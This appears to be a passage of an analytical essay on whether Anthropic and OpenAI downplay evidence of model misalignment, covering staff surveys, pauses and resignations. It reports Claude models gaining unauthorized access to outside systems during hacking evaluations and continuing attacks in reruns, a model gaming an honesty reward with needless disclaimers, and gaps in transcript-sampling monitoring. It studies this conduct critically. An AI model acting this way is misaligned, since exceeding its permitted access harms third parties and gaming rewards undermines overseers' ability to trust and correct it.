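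METR had already criticized Anthropic's use of such answers. In its May review, METR wrote that a staff survey in the February report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the lack of fine distinctions in its questions, and noted that METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including this survey, and only summarized the results.

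The developers in METR's 2025 trial had similarly overestimated how much time AI saved them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a literal reading of a productivity figure Anthropic had given, in which AI helps staff as much as if they could do four hours of any kind of work, including thinking and meetings, in each hour. It says this is very unlikely, but that if it were true, far more advanced AI should be expected much sooner.

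These exaggerated answers could still result from wishful thinking, because employees may want their model to be both powerful and safe. Believing it makes them 12 times as productive is flattering, but it also implies that AI may soon automate much of their research. The same enthusiasm could make staff overestimate a model's abilities and underestimate its misalignment. Productivity surveys can detect only the first error, so they are a poor test of whether developers play down troubling model behavior.

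### Incidents found after OpenAI's disclosure

In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during Anthropic's hacking evaluations. These incidents provide a better test, because Anthropic staff had to decide what the behavior showed about the models. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began checking its records and stopped its cyber evaluations on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. By July 24, Anthropic had identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

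If the company could find the incidents in about a day, they were not very hard to detect. Staff apparently did not search fully until OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts after the tests finished.

A small sample can easily miss rare failures. The first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that were part of the incidents. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1 percent of the runs, it would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and reviewing 10 percent would have raised that chance to 47 percent. A team reviewing such a sample could therefore have found nothing alarming even if it read every transcript correctly.

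The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic wrote on September 9 that it had missed a fourth incident, from January, and found it only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything, so it could have kept quiet about at least those cases. It told them and the public, which counts against deliberate concealment.

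Anthropic's first interpretation of the incidents was more favorable than its later one. In July, the company called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of model alignment, because the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it recognized that its target was real. By August 31, the company had added two alignment problems to its explanation: the models' biased interpretation of evidence and their willingness to cause harm to complete a task.

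On September 9, Anthropic withdrew the strongest version of its July claim. It wrote that it should not have drawn such firm conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said. When researchers reran the newest model from points in the original transcript, it continued the attack in most runs. The encouraging behavior in July may have been luck, like the success of the mission manager whom NASA staff rated too generously.

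Anthropic attributed the weakness of its first analysis to a desire to disclose the incidents quickly. This is plausible, because the reruns and other tests took time, but haste doesn't explain why the company chose the reassuring interpretation instead of leaving the question open. Staff may have preferred that interpretation because it implied an easier fix, or they may have trusted the models' written reasoning too much. One mistake in a favorable direction isn't enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

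Anthropic also used the favorable interpretation outside its own reports. According to a critic's list reproduced by thezvi, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfigured test, and later backed away from that claim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. Communications staff may have had their own reasons for choosing the wording, so the letter is weak evidence of what the investigators believed.

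Anthropic acknowledged in its September post that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Staff had seen milder versions of the same behavior, but had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no solution within its intended limits. An inadequate test can mislead people who have no stake in a release, but the failure still raises the question of whether staff should have taken the milder cases more seriously.

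In its August post, Anthropic reported more direct evidence of people dismissing valid warnings during training. Human reviewers had sometimes rejected automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for too long. Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, so the reviewers may have been overloaded. To look for motivated reasoning, the company could check whether people dismiss warnings about environments they built more often than similar warnings about other people's.

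### Pauses and withheld models

Both companies have also accepted delays in response to worrying evidence. This weakens the claim that developers routinely explain such evidence away, particularly if the delays came before anything had gone wrong in public.

| When in 2026 | What the company held back | Relation to the July attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of training | Before |
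| February to June | Anthropic limited access to its Mythos-class models | Before |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Before |
| July and August | Anthropic paused cyber evaluations and some training | After |
| August and September | OpenAI paused some training | After |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's planned release | After |

In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to a "reviewer" whom the task had never mentioned. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the environments that had encouraged these habits, even though they could have seemed trivial. Staff clearly took the troubling behavior seriously before it had caused public harm, though losing three days of training is a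 much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a release.

The April freeze was more disruptive. Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of its training environments and repaired those environments before using them again. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Some of this work would have benefited the company even if its models posed no danger, because broken environments also produce worse models and weak security exposes trade secrets.

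Amodei defended the limits on Mythos in a reply that thezvi reproduced. He wrote that Anthropic had the first such models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. By his account, the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. But the main concern was what other people might do with the models, and staff may find it easier to admit that customers could misuse a model than that they themselves have trained it badly.

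Anthropic's later pauses came after OpenAI had disclosed its incident and Anthropic had found its own. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By then, its staff had to respond to real victims and public attention, so the pauses are weaker evidence of how they would treat an ambiguous warning.

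OpenAI's pauses also followed public harm. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack in July, and the Associated Press reported another pause in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. This is better evidence of caution than the training pauses, because OpenAI acted before customers had used the model. But the Hugging Face attack had already shown what could happen when agents exceeded their permitted access, which made similar test results harder to dismiss.

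Anthropic is the only source for several of the early precautions. It described some while explaining its response to the incidents and others while answering a critic. A company may publicize the warnings it acted on and never mention those it ignored. If staff received ten similar warnings and acted on three, a list of only those three would make them look much more careful than they were.

Pauses are also compatible with a modest bias. Suppose a company would stop a training run whenever it thought the risk of serious harm was above 2 percent, but its staff halve every risk they estimate. They would judge a true risk of 10 percent to be 5 percent and correctly stop the run, but they would judge a true risk of 3 percent to be 1.5 percent and wrongly carry on. The bias would change the decision only in borderline cases, where outsiders are least likely to notice a mistake.

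Rules set in advance could help with these cases. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes counting signs of misalignment during training and using them to decide whether to continue or change a run. This limits the influence of optimism only if staff agree beforehand on how many signs should stop the run. Anthropic has moved away from such rules in one respect. The critic quoted by thezvi complained that its current safety policy abandons earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, but a flexible rule also leaves people more room to reach the decision they want.

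### When worried employees leave

A company's staff can become more optimistic on average without anyone changing their mind, if the people who leave are more worried about risk than those who stay. The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic announced their resignations after the 2026 incidents.

Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers. Eighty put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent, and 20 put it at 40 percent. The average is 12 percent. If 15 of those 20 resign, the average among the remaining researchers falls to about 7 percent, although nobody has seen new evidence or reasoned badly. The median is 5 percent before and after the resignations, so the effect depends on how the company summarizes its staff's views.

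Departures can also make outsiders look more worried. Suppose the 15 researchers join an evaluation nonprofit whose 15 existing staff put the risk at 12 percent on average, the same as the company's average before the departures. The nonprofit's average rises to 26 percent, 19 points above the company's new average, and someone comparing the two might blame the gap on the company's financial interests. Comparisons of toxicologists by employer have the same problem, except that toxicologists sort themselves by choosing a job instead of by leaving one.

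Losing a few people can matter more than these averages suggest. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in 2026. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that companies building the technology were not being nearly careful enough. If a less worried person takes over such a job, the company's published assessments may become more reassuring even though the average view of its staff barely changes. Dismissals could have a similar effect, whatever the reason.

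But not everyone who leaves over safety has a high estimate of catastrophic risk. According to thezvi, Robinson is not especially worried about threats to humanity's survival and was more concerned with ordinary failures of safety culture. Employees also leave for better pay, to start companies or because they are tired, and some of them may be less worried than their colleagues. Resignations alone therefore don't show whether the average risk estimate among a company's employees has risen or fallen.

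A company could measure how departures change its researchers' average risk estimate by asking them for private estimates every few months and recording the last estimate of anyone who leaves. If the average falls but the estimates of those who stay don't change, departures explain the drop. If the estimates of those who stay also fall, the cause of that fall could be learning or bias. An outside group could then show the same evidence to researchers who recently left and those who stayed, and compare how much each person's estimate changes.
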